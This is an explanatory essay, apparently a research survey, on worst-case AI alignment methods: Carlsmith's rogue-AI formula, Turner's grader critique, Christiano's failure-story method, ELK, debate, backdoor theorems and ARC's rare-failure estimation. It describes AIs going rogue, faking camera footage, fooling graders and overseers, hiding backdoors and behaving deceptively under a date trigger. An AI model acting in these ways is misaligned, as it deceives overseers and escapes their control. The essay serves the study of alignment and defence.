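The step is less secure for AIs of intermediate ability. Carlsmith hopes for systems that can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take, but can still help greatly with safety research. If people could detect every strategy open to such a system, superhuman strategies would no longer be a problem, though people would still need to check enough of the system's actions in time. He warns that an AI's abilities will probably be uneven, so one that is roughly human-level overall may be superhuman at something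 dangerous. He concludes that restricting an AI's options is most promising for earlier systems, and that developers of a superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motives.

### Is it a flaw to be safe only in the right circumstances?

Most people would fail the omnipotence test, or at least nobody would want to run it on them, yet they work safely with each other every day. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith gave the example of an office worker who could embezzle money from his company. The company has security measures, and he also has to think about the law and what other people would say, so the company doesn't have to rely on his being a saint.

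Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, lists four features of an AI's motives that affect whether it goes rogue, meaning that it seeks power against its developers' wishes or resists correction. They are its ambition for the power it would gain (A), its aversion to failing (F), its inhibition about the methods involved (I), and its satisfaction with the best option that isn't rogue (N). If p is the probability that going rogue would succeed, a simple version of the choice is that the AI goes rogue when

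pA − (1 − p)F − I > N

Take an AI with A = 10, F = 20, I = 2 and N = 3, in arbitrary units. It goes rogue only if its chance of success is above 83%. Good security could keep the chance far below that, and this AI would then behave well while the security held. If it became omnipotent, p would be 1 and its aversion to failure would no longer matter. It would then go rogue, since 10 − 2 is more than 3.

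To pass the test with the same ambition and satisfaction, it would need an inhibition of at least 7. Even that might not be enough, because an omnipotent AI can choose the method it minds least. An AI that hates lying could look for a way to take over without telling a lie. The company's precautions against embezzlement work mainly by lowering p or raising F, so they make no difference in Yudkowsky's test.

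Whether this AI already has a flaw depends on what it would do in extreme circumstances. A bridge that would collapse under a thousand times its rated load is not badly designed, because engineers control the load and the bridge does nothing to increase it. But an AI with some ambition has a reason to look for ways to raise p. If it is clever enough to find them, its good behaviour depends on a limit that it is trying to remove. Yudkowsky's second step is strong against such a design, but much weaker against an AI that would only become confused or useless outside its normal conditions.

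There is also a difficulty with his question about why anyone would write such a program, because developers train a network and then try to work out what motives it has, rather than writing those motives line by line. They may therefore agree that a flaw exists without knowing how to produce an AI that lacks it.

Carlsmith thinks developers can aim for AIs with less than perfect motives. He borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A sovereign AI has values so good that people could let it shape the whole future without being able to correct it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but doesn't seize control. A perfect sovereign would pass the omnipotence test even though it took over the world, because the result would be good. Carlsmith wants corrigible AIs that follow instructions safely, and he says they need to be corrigible only in the environments and at the ability levels that matter in practice.

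Carlsmith draws an analogy with image classifiers. They mislabel some altered pictures that a person would label correctly, so they evidently don't recognise cats quite as people do, but they can still be reliable enough on new photographs. Similarly, an AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in a few odd cases, and still refuse to lie in every case that comes up. Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could be disastrous if an AI optimised for it extremely hard. But a rule against lying works more like a filter on actions, and he has seen no comparable argument that a slightly wrong filter leads to a takeover.

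A commenter on the essay objected that an AI that only wants reward would behave well while it couldn't escape its developers' control, and might stop as soon as it could. An image classifier has no such reason to behave differently later. Carlsmith treats deliberate deception as a separate problem that developers must rule out first, so his analogy helps only after that. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to reject power.

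His argument works for AIs of intermediate ability under real constraints, but not for an AI that can change its circumstances at will. For the constrained AIs, safety that depends on circumstances is normal and can be enough.

### Does the AI need a perfect goal?

If an AI searches every possible plan for the one that scores highest, any mistake in the scoring seems fatal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this problem comes from designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. Even if the grader is supposed to measure how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor doesn't care about diamonds, so it has a strong incentive to look for plans that fool the grader.

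As with Garrabrant's random numbers, the problem gets worse as more plans are searched. If many plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow the same normal distribution, the plan that looks best out of 10 will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the one that looks best out of a million by about 4.9. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Real graders may make much larger errors in unusual cases, such as when a plan includes a message that confuses the people grading it.

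Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. They behave alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that she overrates plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find a meaningless scribble that would score ten million in his model of her. The first child might understand her just as well, but he has no use for the scribble, because it wouldn't be hard work.

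Turner thinks the same problem would arise for goals as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so the complexity of human values can't be its source. He also doubts that making the grader smarter along with the actor would solve it. Checking a plan may usually be easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the inventor knows how the checker works and is trying to fool it. He doesn't object to using a grader in training if the result is an agent that cares about diamonds themselves. Such an agent's values guide its search, and it would want to avoid plans that corrupt its own judgement. It can therefore have values that would lead it to choose badly in some situations, as long as it recognises and avoids those situations.

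This applies the non-adversarial principle, and it removes one reason for thinking that only an AI whose measure of success can't be fooled could pass the omnipotence test. The best reply is that it moves the difficulty elsewhere. One critic pointed out that any useful AI must select its plans very strongly, whatever happens inside it, so its developers need some reason to expect it to select for good outcomes. Most proposals with any chance of working rely on information from people about what is good, and people make mistakes. Instilling exactly the right values is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. With a bad enough grader, the AI manipulates the grader, and with bad enough instilled values, it fights people for resources to pursue its inhuman goals. Turner's side answered that an AI with an ordinary decent person's present values might do about as well as one with idealised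 values, so the design that instils values could tolerate more error. By the end, the two sides largely agreed on the distinction between the designs but disagreed about how hard each would be to get right.

Developers may not be able to choose between the two. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports that AIs have already shown various signs of "fitness-seeking", which includes wanting whatever training rewards. It proposes satisfying such wants when doing so takes few resources, for example by giving an AI the high score it wants unless developers catch it behaving dangerously. In the formula above, this raises N, the AI's satisfaction with behaving well. But an omnipotent AI wouldn't need its developers to supply the score, and might take control of the scoring to guarantee a high one. Turner gives a good reason to avoid such motives, but he can't guarantee that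 training will avoid them.

### What would passing take?

An AI that pauses when it gains new powers seems the easiest kind to get through the test. It must reliably detect the gain and accept the pause even when it could easily prevent it. Because pausing delays its current task, getting it to accept the pause is another case of the off-switch problem.

Carlsmith doubts that absolute rules, such as one against resisting, are a good idea, because an AI that gives infinite weight to "don't lie" could become obsessed with reducing even the tiniest chance that something it does counts as a lie. He would give such rules finite weight. In the formula, a large enough ambition can outweigh any finite inhibition, so the AI's ambition has to be limited too. That limit conflicts to some extent with what customers want. They often want an AI that pursues results over months or years, though few need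 one that cares about the rest of time.

Developers would then have to show that the AI passes, and they can't do so by making it omnipotent. They face the same difficulty well before that point. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which going rogue could actually succeed. If an AI makes the wrong choice the first time it could take over the world, there may be nobody left in a position to correct it. The evidence has to come from safe situations, and he proposes four steps:

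1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in safe situations, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until there are good grounds for confidence about the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those situations.

Completing all four would still not show that an AI passes the omnipotence test, because they cover only the dangerous situations the AI will actually meet. Nobody has completed them for a system that could take over the world, and nobody understands any current system's motives well enough to say what it would do with unlimited power. Showing that a system fails is easier than showing that it passes. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real harm with far less power, so they fail a much weaker version of the test.

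Developers can already apply the test to their own safety arguments by removing every claim that the AI won't know something or can't do something, then seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For today's systems it generally won't, so developers need to check the removed claims each time the AI becomes more capable.

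## How do researchers use the worst case to look for alignment methods?

Christiano looks for training methods whose safety doesn't depend on guesses about an AI's limits. In *My research methodology*, he describes working mostly on paper: he proposes an algorithm, tries to tell a plausible story about how it fails, and then changes the algorithm. The algorithm must also be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall far behind those who ignore alignment. Without that requirement the problem would be trivial, because an AI that does nothing can't deceive anyone.

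A failure story is a concrete account, consistent with what is known, of how a proposal leads to egregious misalignment. It need not be likely. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm, perhaps only as an outline that covers a whole family of algorithms.
2. Tell a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or show that it is uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story, such as what the AI has learned and which actions it takes. Drop the story if the details contradict each other or anything known about the world.
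4. If the story still looks possible, change the algorithm to handle it, or find a new one.
5. If no new algorithm comes to mind, examine the story again. It may depend on something that a reasonable assumption about the world would rule out, in which case state the assumption and go on.
6. If no failure story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more precisely, which makes stories easier to find. A precise algorithm that still has none is ready for experiments.

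Christiano is willing to add the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with aligned AIs can copy any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, and so keep their share of influence. He can then ignore stories in which the aligned side loses only because good aims are harder to pursue.

If every algorithm fails, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count such an argument as a kind of success, because it would show what further assumptions any working method needs. One commenter compared this to how Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, worked on impossibility proofs by alternating between trying to prove that a task was impossible and trying to do it.

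### Three proposals and how they fail

Christiano's first example relies on human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and controls some motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings.

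In the failure story, the predictive model is more accurate about the world than the raters are. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways no rater could notice and using it to fake what the cameras show. The faked footage can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. He fills in details to check that the story is coherent. For example, the developers might want a new computing cluster. The AI's design includes configuration files with a security hole that nobody understands, and the AI sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

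People can't describe a plan beyond their own understanding, so a commenter retold the story with stupider developers. Some goblins train an AI of ordinary human intelligence to assemble furniture, and they rate it by how much assembled furniture they see. They lose track of anything out of sight for a couple of minutes. The AI learns to switch off the cameras and drag in furniture from the office next door. The goblins conclude that the AI can create furniture by magic, and they keep replacing the pieces that vanish from the office.

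More careful raters would still have only the videos to judge from. Christiano's next proposal therefore gives them AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed, as in iterated amplification and debate, two schemes for judging work that is too hard for an unaided person.

In this failure story, the AI has knowledge that the assistants can't reach. Gradient descent tries a huge number of models of physics on a huge number of videos and settles on a good one, which can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Finding this model took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and produced too many intermediate results to store in the network. So the assistants can't break the search into small steps and go through the evidence with a person. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, but if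 they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and again nobody can tell that the plan is bad.

The story shows that better judges are not enough if the important facts stay inside a model that they can't read. Imitative generalisation is an attempt to avoid such models. Gradient descent would no longer be free to choose any model that predicts well. Instead, the developers search for a description of the world, h, that people can understand, perhaps with AI help. The description should seem plausible to people and should let them predict the data D. One can write its score as

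score(h) = log P(h) + log P(D | h)

where P(h) is how plausible people find h, and P(D | h) is the probability they give to the data when they use it.

Now suppose that h describes the world as atoms and includes an easy way to read the camera's data off the simulation. Let T be a statement that links atoms to something people care about, such as which arrangements of atoms are a living person. Adding T to h doesn't improve the predictions, because h already predicts every pixel. It also makes the description longer and can't make it more plausible, since P(h and T) is at most P(h). If people give T a probability of one in a thousand given h, adding it lowers the score by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The search therefore leaves T out, and people can predict the video but don't learn whether anyone in it is alive.

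When Christiano added detail to this story, he found a contradiction, because no computer can simulate in detail every atom in a world that contains the computer. In a revised version that was consistent, the AI reasons roughly about some parts of the world and uses concepts that are simpler than human ones or just alien to humans. The lack of a link between the AI's concepts and human ones causes the same problem, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

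Another commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they could no longer predict what they cared about and then order a new search. They might well notice, but a new search with the same score would favour the same kind of description. The developers would have to change what the score rewards, and that would be a new proposal to test against new stories.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), took up the problem of unreadable models in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a model to report what it knows when its cameras may be misleading. ARC recommended the report as the clearest way to understand its research method. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, covers only straightforward questions, meaning those with an unambiguous right answer that the model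 knows.

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. If a robber comes in, the AI may open a trapdoor under him. It may also choose actions that let him take the diamond but leave a picture of it in front of the camera, because the video ends with what looks like a diamond in either case.

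To predict the second video correctly, the predictor's calculations must represent that the diamond is gone and the picture is there. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. More cameras would expose simple tricks, but a sufficiently capable planner could fool those too.

The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. A direct translator uses the predictor's state to report what happened. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

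| Situation | Used in training? | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and leaves a convincing picture | No | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data give no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the developers added convincing thefts and asked people to label them from the video, people would answer "Yes" and training would penalise the direct translator for being right. If the developers instead staged some thefts and labelled them correctly, a reporter that simulates a person who knows about those tricks would also pass, but it would still be wrong about tricks that nobody has thought of.

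Christiano and colleagues present the search for a better strategy as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker looks for a possible case in which that method fails. The breaker can choose how the predictor works internally, as long as training might plausibly produce such a predictor. She must then describe a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training as the direct translator.

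The builder might begin by improving the labels. AI assistants could teach the labellers until they understood everything the predictor understands. The breaker replies that gradient descent may discover things more efficiently than science that people can follow, even with AI help. Developers would then have to limit what the predictor learns so that the labellers could keep up, which would make it uncompetitive. Wherever the predictor knows more than the labellers, a simulation of the labellers can still give wrong answers.

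The builder might then leave the labels alone and make training favour simple or fast reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning seems wasteful when the predictor has already worked out what happened. The breaker can respond by describing a predictor whose concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is slower and more complicated than simulating a person. A preference for simplicity or speed then favours the wrong reporter, the one that simulates a person.

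ARC offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* relies on the fact that a human simulator must give the same answer whenever two videos look the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other, while a direct translator's answers would differ. The developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

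ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers. When a blurred video would leave a person 80% sure that the diamond is there, this reporter answers "Yes" about 80% of the time. The predictor's state determines which cases get a "Yes", but in a way unrelated to the diamond. If a robber has taken the diamond in 1,000 such cases, the reporter gets about 800 wrong. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, and when simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, simulating a person and adding randomness is still simpler and faster than translating.

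The builder has learned that the answers must vary for the right reason, which is harder to reward. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described ELK as unsolved in the worst case, because ARC could find a case that defeated each training strategy it had thought of. It said such cases might or might not come up in practice. A counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it is not evidence that reporters trained with it would usually mislead people. ARC has since moved on to more concrete technical problems.

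### Why the worst case can be easier to study

Christiano gives three reasons why his very demanding standard might make the research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple or extreme examples, such as the diamond, because an algorithm that works in the worst case should work in those too. And they don't need to know what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive, because they have considered a wide range of possibilities.

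A commenter was persuaded only by the last of these. An algorithm has to survive every plausible failure story, and quickly thinking of one does not cover the rest. The commenter also worried that solutions might work in toy examples but fail in real systems. Christiano replied that researchers can keep working quickly until failure stories become hard to find, which he thought was a long way off. He suspected that an algorithm that reached that point would have roughly the right shape, but he was not sure how close it would be to working.

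Critics also complain that real networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano agrees, but he expects powerful models to do some reasoning that resembles logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubts a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, and he knows of no alignment proposal that works because a model is complicated. A larger model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. If a method worked only on simple reasoning, he would find out when he moved on to harder cases.

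Computer scientists already use a similar procedure to write programs automatically, as Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, noted in the comments. Finding an alignment method means showing that

there is an x such that, for every s in S, x is safe in s

where x is a proposal and S is the set of plausible situations. It is hard to search for x while checking every s at once. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a computer alternates between two easier searches. It looks for a situation that defeats the current proposal and adds it to a list, then looks for a new proposal that handles everything on the list.

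Suppose that the computer has to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b:

| Proposed program | Pairs on the list so far | New pair that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Return a | none | (0, 1) |
| Return b | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Always return 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Return a if a ≥ b, otherwise b | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 3) | none |

A program that always returns 1 is right about every pair on the list but is still a terrible program. Similarly, an alignment proposal can address every known failure story without solving the underlying problem. A computer can sometimes prove that no pair makes the last program fail. An alignment researcher who can't find a failure story has only her unsuccessful search as evidence, which is weaker than a proof and depends on how hard and how well she has looked.

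Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no known plausible failure story at 25–50%. The chance of finding one that works would have to be lower if the search for failure stories could miss any. He is optimistic partly because he finds that researchers in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. He also notes that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and then work at scale, so a simple alignment algorithm might do the same. He admits that these are intuitions, and that feasibility is one of his biggest worries about the method.

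Even if theoretical research succeeds, Christiano thinks the practical work could eventually exceed it by orders of magnitude. He expects any good proposal to depend on quantities that only experiments can measure, such as whether alignment makes training 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive. He also sees perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, so he wants researchers to do theoretical and practical work at the same time.

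### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper who hears everything. She is also simpler to reason about than a realistic one, because nobody has to estimate how many spies are listening or how clever they are. Christiano himself compares his approach to the early method of modern cryptography, which he says was, in effect, to tell a story about how someone might learn something about your secret. In one such story, you encrypt "yes" or "no" with a published key, and the same word always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't reverse the encryption, but she can encrypt both words herself and see which result matches yours, so making decryption hard isn't enough.

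Cryptographers gradually replaced the stories with precise definitions. One is semantic security, which requires that the ciphertext not help anyone with realistic computing power learn anything about the message beyond its length. In an equivalent test, an attacker chooses two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. She should be right only negligibly more often than half the time. The yes-or-no cipher fails because she would always be right. Christiano hopes that "plausible failure story" will become more precise in a similar way, though he grants that nobody can specify a story about the whole world as exactly as a graph.

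Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Attackers have broken practical systems with security proofs, because a proof covers only the attacks that its definitions and assumptions allow for. Dai also asked what Christiano would do if researchers could never be very confident that their definitions, assumptions and proofs about AI were correct.

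Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system before anyone builds it, and that its designers leave it vulnerable because most people don't care much about security. He expected that he could find attacks that most security proofs don't cover, even without being an expert. He suggested testing this on a paper with a security proof for SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. After a quick look, he guessed that people already knew of an important weakness in the proof. He said he might become more pessimistic if he saw concrete cases in which experts had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

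He also doubted that the comparison was close enough to support strong conclusions. Cryptographers defend systems against enemies who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating an enemy, and he was unsure whether the two problems behave alike. He never expected a full proof of safety. Before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties can be proved, tests on inputs designed to make it fail, and experiments under the least favourable training conditions the safety argument allows.

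If Christiano is right about why secure systems fail, his reply is good news for alignment theory, since theorists can find the gaps. But AI companies could also know about a gap and release the system anyway.

### Which failure stories count?

Shah liked the method but was unsure that he could use it himself. He offered a general failure story that seems to fit any algorithm:

1. Developers train a model, but there is some circumstance C that they never considered.
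2. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in C.
3. C happens, and the model does something disastrous.

Nobody can consider every circumstance, so some version of this story is always possible. If it counts against an algorithm, every algorithm fails, and researchers can't use the method to tell good algorithms from bad ones.

Christiano said that he starts from stories much like this one, but then asks what the rule is and why its failure in C would lead the AI to kill people, since an AI in an unfamiliar situation might just stop working. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and can ask for more detail about any part. But a model may have billions of parameters, so he can't ask for every detail, and after a limited number of questions he has to accept that the story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion.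 Shah answered that he didn't have the necessary intuitions yet, and that this was a remark about himself more than a criticism of the method.

A researcher who finds a failure story may know that something is wrong with an algorithm but still have to judge whether to repair it or abandon it. Christiano's work on iterated amplification is an example. Shah pointed out that people had raised a difficult case for the scheme years earlier, in which the AI has to translate between two languages with the help of people who each know only one. Christiano remembered discussing it in about 2016. He said he had probably always had a failure story for the scheme, but until at least mid-2017 he had thought it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients.

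The diamond example depends less on taste, because the breaker must describe both a predictor and a bad reporter that training would favour, and other people can check whether the two fit together. Teaching someone to think of a new algorithm is harder. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide based mostly on conversations with Christiano, begins with a fictional wizard who compares inventing algorithms to writing books. The wizard says that people who read many books sometimes become able to write them, but nobody knows how this happens.

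Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, thought his colleagues were far too reluctant to rule out failure stories by adding assumptions. He blamed a habit from machine learning, where researchers usually assume nothing about the function a network has to learn. For an AI agent, that function describes its environment, so someone who follows the habit can't even assume that the environment contains a powerful oversight body that helps keep the AI aligned.

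Holtman had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which make it less capable in specific ways so that overseers can keep control. He could still imagine a disaster in which the agent's model wrongly predicts that a plan to remove the interlocks would leave the agent's computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan. He proposed to assume that this mistake is very unlikely, support the assumption with simulations and experiments on trained models, and accept the small remaining risk. He asked whether Christiano's method would allow this.

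Christiano's rules allow new assumptions as long as researchers state them and have reason to believe them. Holtman's assumption differs from the strategy-stealing assumption because it concerns how rare a mistake is. A strong search favours plans that the model overrates, as with Turner's grader, so experiments would support Holtman's assumption only if they tested the model on plans selected by such a search.

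## What has research against unlimited adversaries produced?

Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computation questions a prover that has unlimited computation and may be lying. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however much it computes, should be able to convince the verifier of a false one except with a very small probability.

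Suppose two networks each have 50 dots, with lines between some of them. The prover claims that the networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier can't try every relabelling, because there are about 3 × 10^64 of them. Instead, she secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one she picked. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A lying prover has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 rounds in a row.

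More computation can't help the liar, because the shuffled network contains no information about which network the verifier picked. But like the one-time pad, this protection fails Yudkowsky's omnipotence test.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a verifier can check far more than this. With the right protocol, she can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. One such problem is determining who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly.

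### Debate

These protocols need a claim with an exact mathematical definition, and "this plan is good for us" doesn't have one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed keeping the weak checker but adding a second AI. The two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces her. *AI safety via debate* proves that if both AIs play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who reads only one AI's argument can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof.

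For example, debater A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, when the real total is £499,000. The judge has time to look at one invoice.

1. A splits the invoices into two halves and gives a subtotal for each. The subtotals must add up to £500,000, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Debater B picks a half with a wrong subtotal.
3. A splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one invoice is left, which takes ten rounds.
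4. The judge looks at that invoice and sees that A has misstated it.

If A's original claim had been true, A could have given the true subtotal every time, and B would have had nothing to attack. So A loses by lying about the total, even though the judge never adds anything up.

The proof relies on B knowing which half to pick, which B can always work out with unlimited computation. Real AIs have limited computation, and Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem this can cause in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). In debates they ran between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could give a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and the honest debater might be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to find the bad step.

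Factoring shows how this can happen. Let N be the product of two secret prime numbers, each 1,024 bits long. A computer can quickly prove that N isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors with an ordinary computer. Debater A claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. A splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. B knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, and neither does A. If B guesses each time, it has to guess right about 1,024 times in a row. (The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but for most questions she has no such test.)

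Changing the judge's rule doesn't solve the problem. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, dishonest debaters win with arguments like A's. If she instead rejects any long argument that the opponent says has a flaw somewhere, dishonest debaters can defeat sound arguments too.

Garrabrant would call this a failure to scale down, because the proof needs an honest debater of unlimited ability.

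### Making the liar find the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks an estimate it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

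In the factoring example, suppose the prover splits the range into 1,000 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no divisor. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9%. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the prover hasn't established that N is prime. To win, the dishonest prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it now has to solve the hard problem itself.

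The drawback is that honest provers can lose in the same way. If a sound argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, the estimator can again give each step a probability of 99.9%, which leaves the conclusion in doubt. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument based on 1,000 measurements, of which any 600 would be enough, is stable. A long mathematical proof usually isn't, at least when a debater splits it up in the obvious way.

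The theorem also requires an estimator that uses about as much computation as the prover, and it describes the best strategies for the two AIs, which training may not find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have thus replaced an unlimited adversary with a bounded one roughly as strong as its opponent, which is a more realistic assumption for two copies of the same model. Nobody yet knows how many of the important questions in AI safety have stable arguments.

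### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Researchers have also proved that some defences are impossible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. The contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

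If the company can only try inputs and look at the outputs, it will practically never find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. For some simple kinds of model, the company provably can't detect a backdoor even if it can read all the weights and the training data. These results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer, so a defender with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors.

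*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu, describes when defence against backdoors is possible. It defines a game in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters a function so that it gives a different output on the trigger but behaves the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

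One defence is to train a fresh copy of the function on its own answers to random inputs. These will almost never include the trigger, so the copy won't learn the altered output, and the defender can check whether the copy and the function disagree on the input in question. This works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For a class as broad as all programs of moderate size, "Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" shows that no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size a scrambled one came from. Decision trees have an efficient defence, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn them.

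These results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser's contractor designs the model around a secret key, while gradient descent has no key and doesn't search for ways to hide anything. But the theorems do rule out a general test for certifying, from the finished model alone, that it has no backdoor. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about where the model came from, which would be much less safe if an untrusted AI had helped write the weights.

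A model can also hide bad behaviour without any cryptography. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Finding this behaviour would not require forging a signature, but ordinary testing could easily miss it.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC now works mainly on such rare failures. An ARC overview, which its author says doesn't represent the whole organisation's views, describes the plan as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The estimate has to be adversarially robust because training to lower it favours any model whose risk it underestimates, just as Turner's actor looks for plans that fool the grader.

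*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains why running the model many times and counting the catastrophes isn't enough to make such an estimate. Suppose testing shows that the chance of a bad action on a random input is at most one in a million. If a billion people each use the model once a day, that could still mean 1,000 bad actions a day. A developer might want the chance to be closer to 10^-30, but nobody can run the roughly 10^30 tests needed to confirm that.

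ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how understanding a model could help. A slow but careful detector examines the model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million. If someone can establish from the structure of the model that the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

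Checking this by sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. But if the same hidden plan caused all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as 10^-6, a trillion times the estimate of 10^-18. The difficulty is establishing that the conditions are independent when the model may be trying to make them coincide.

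ARC therefore wants estimates that are "mechanistic", a term it hasn't fully defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unchecked inputs are like the checked ones. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Treating those inputs as a representative sample would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2^n, which is practically 0, because nothing yet found in the network's structure explains why the other outputs would be 1. Extrapolating from the tested inputs would be risky with a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input anyone tries. If the output is in fact always 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that to exist, and the estimator should change its answer once given it.

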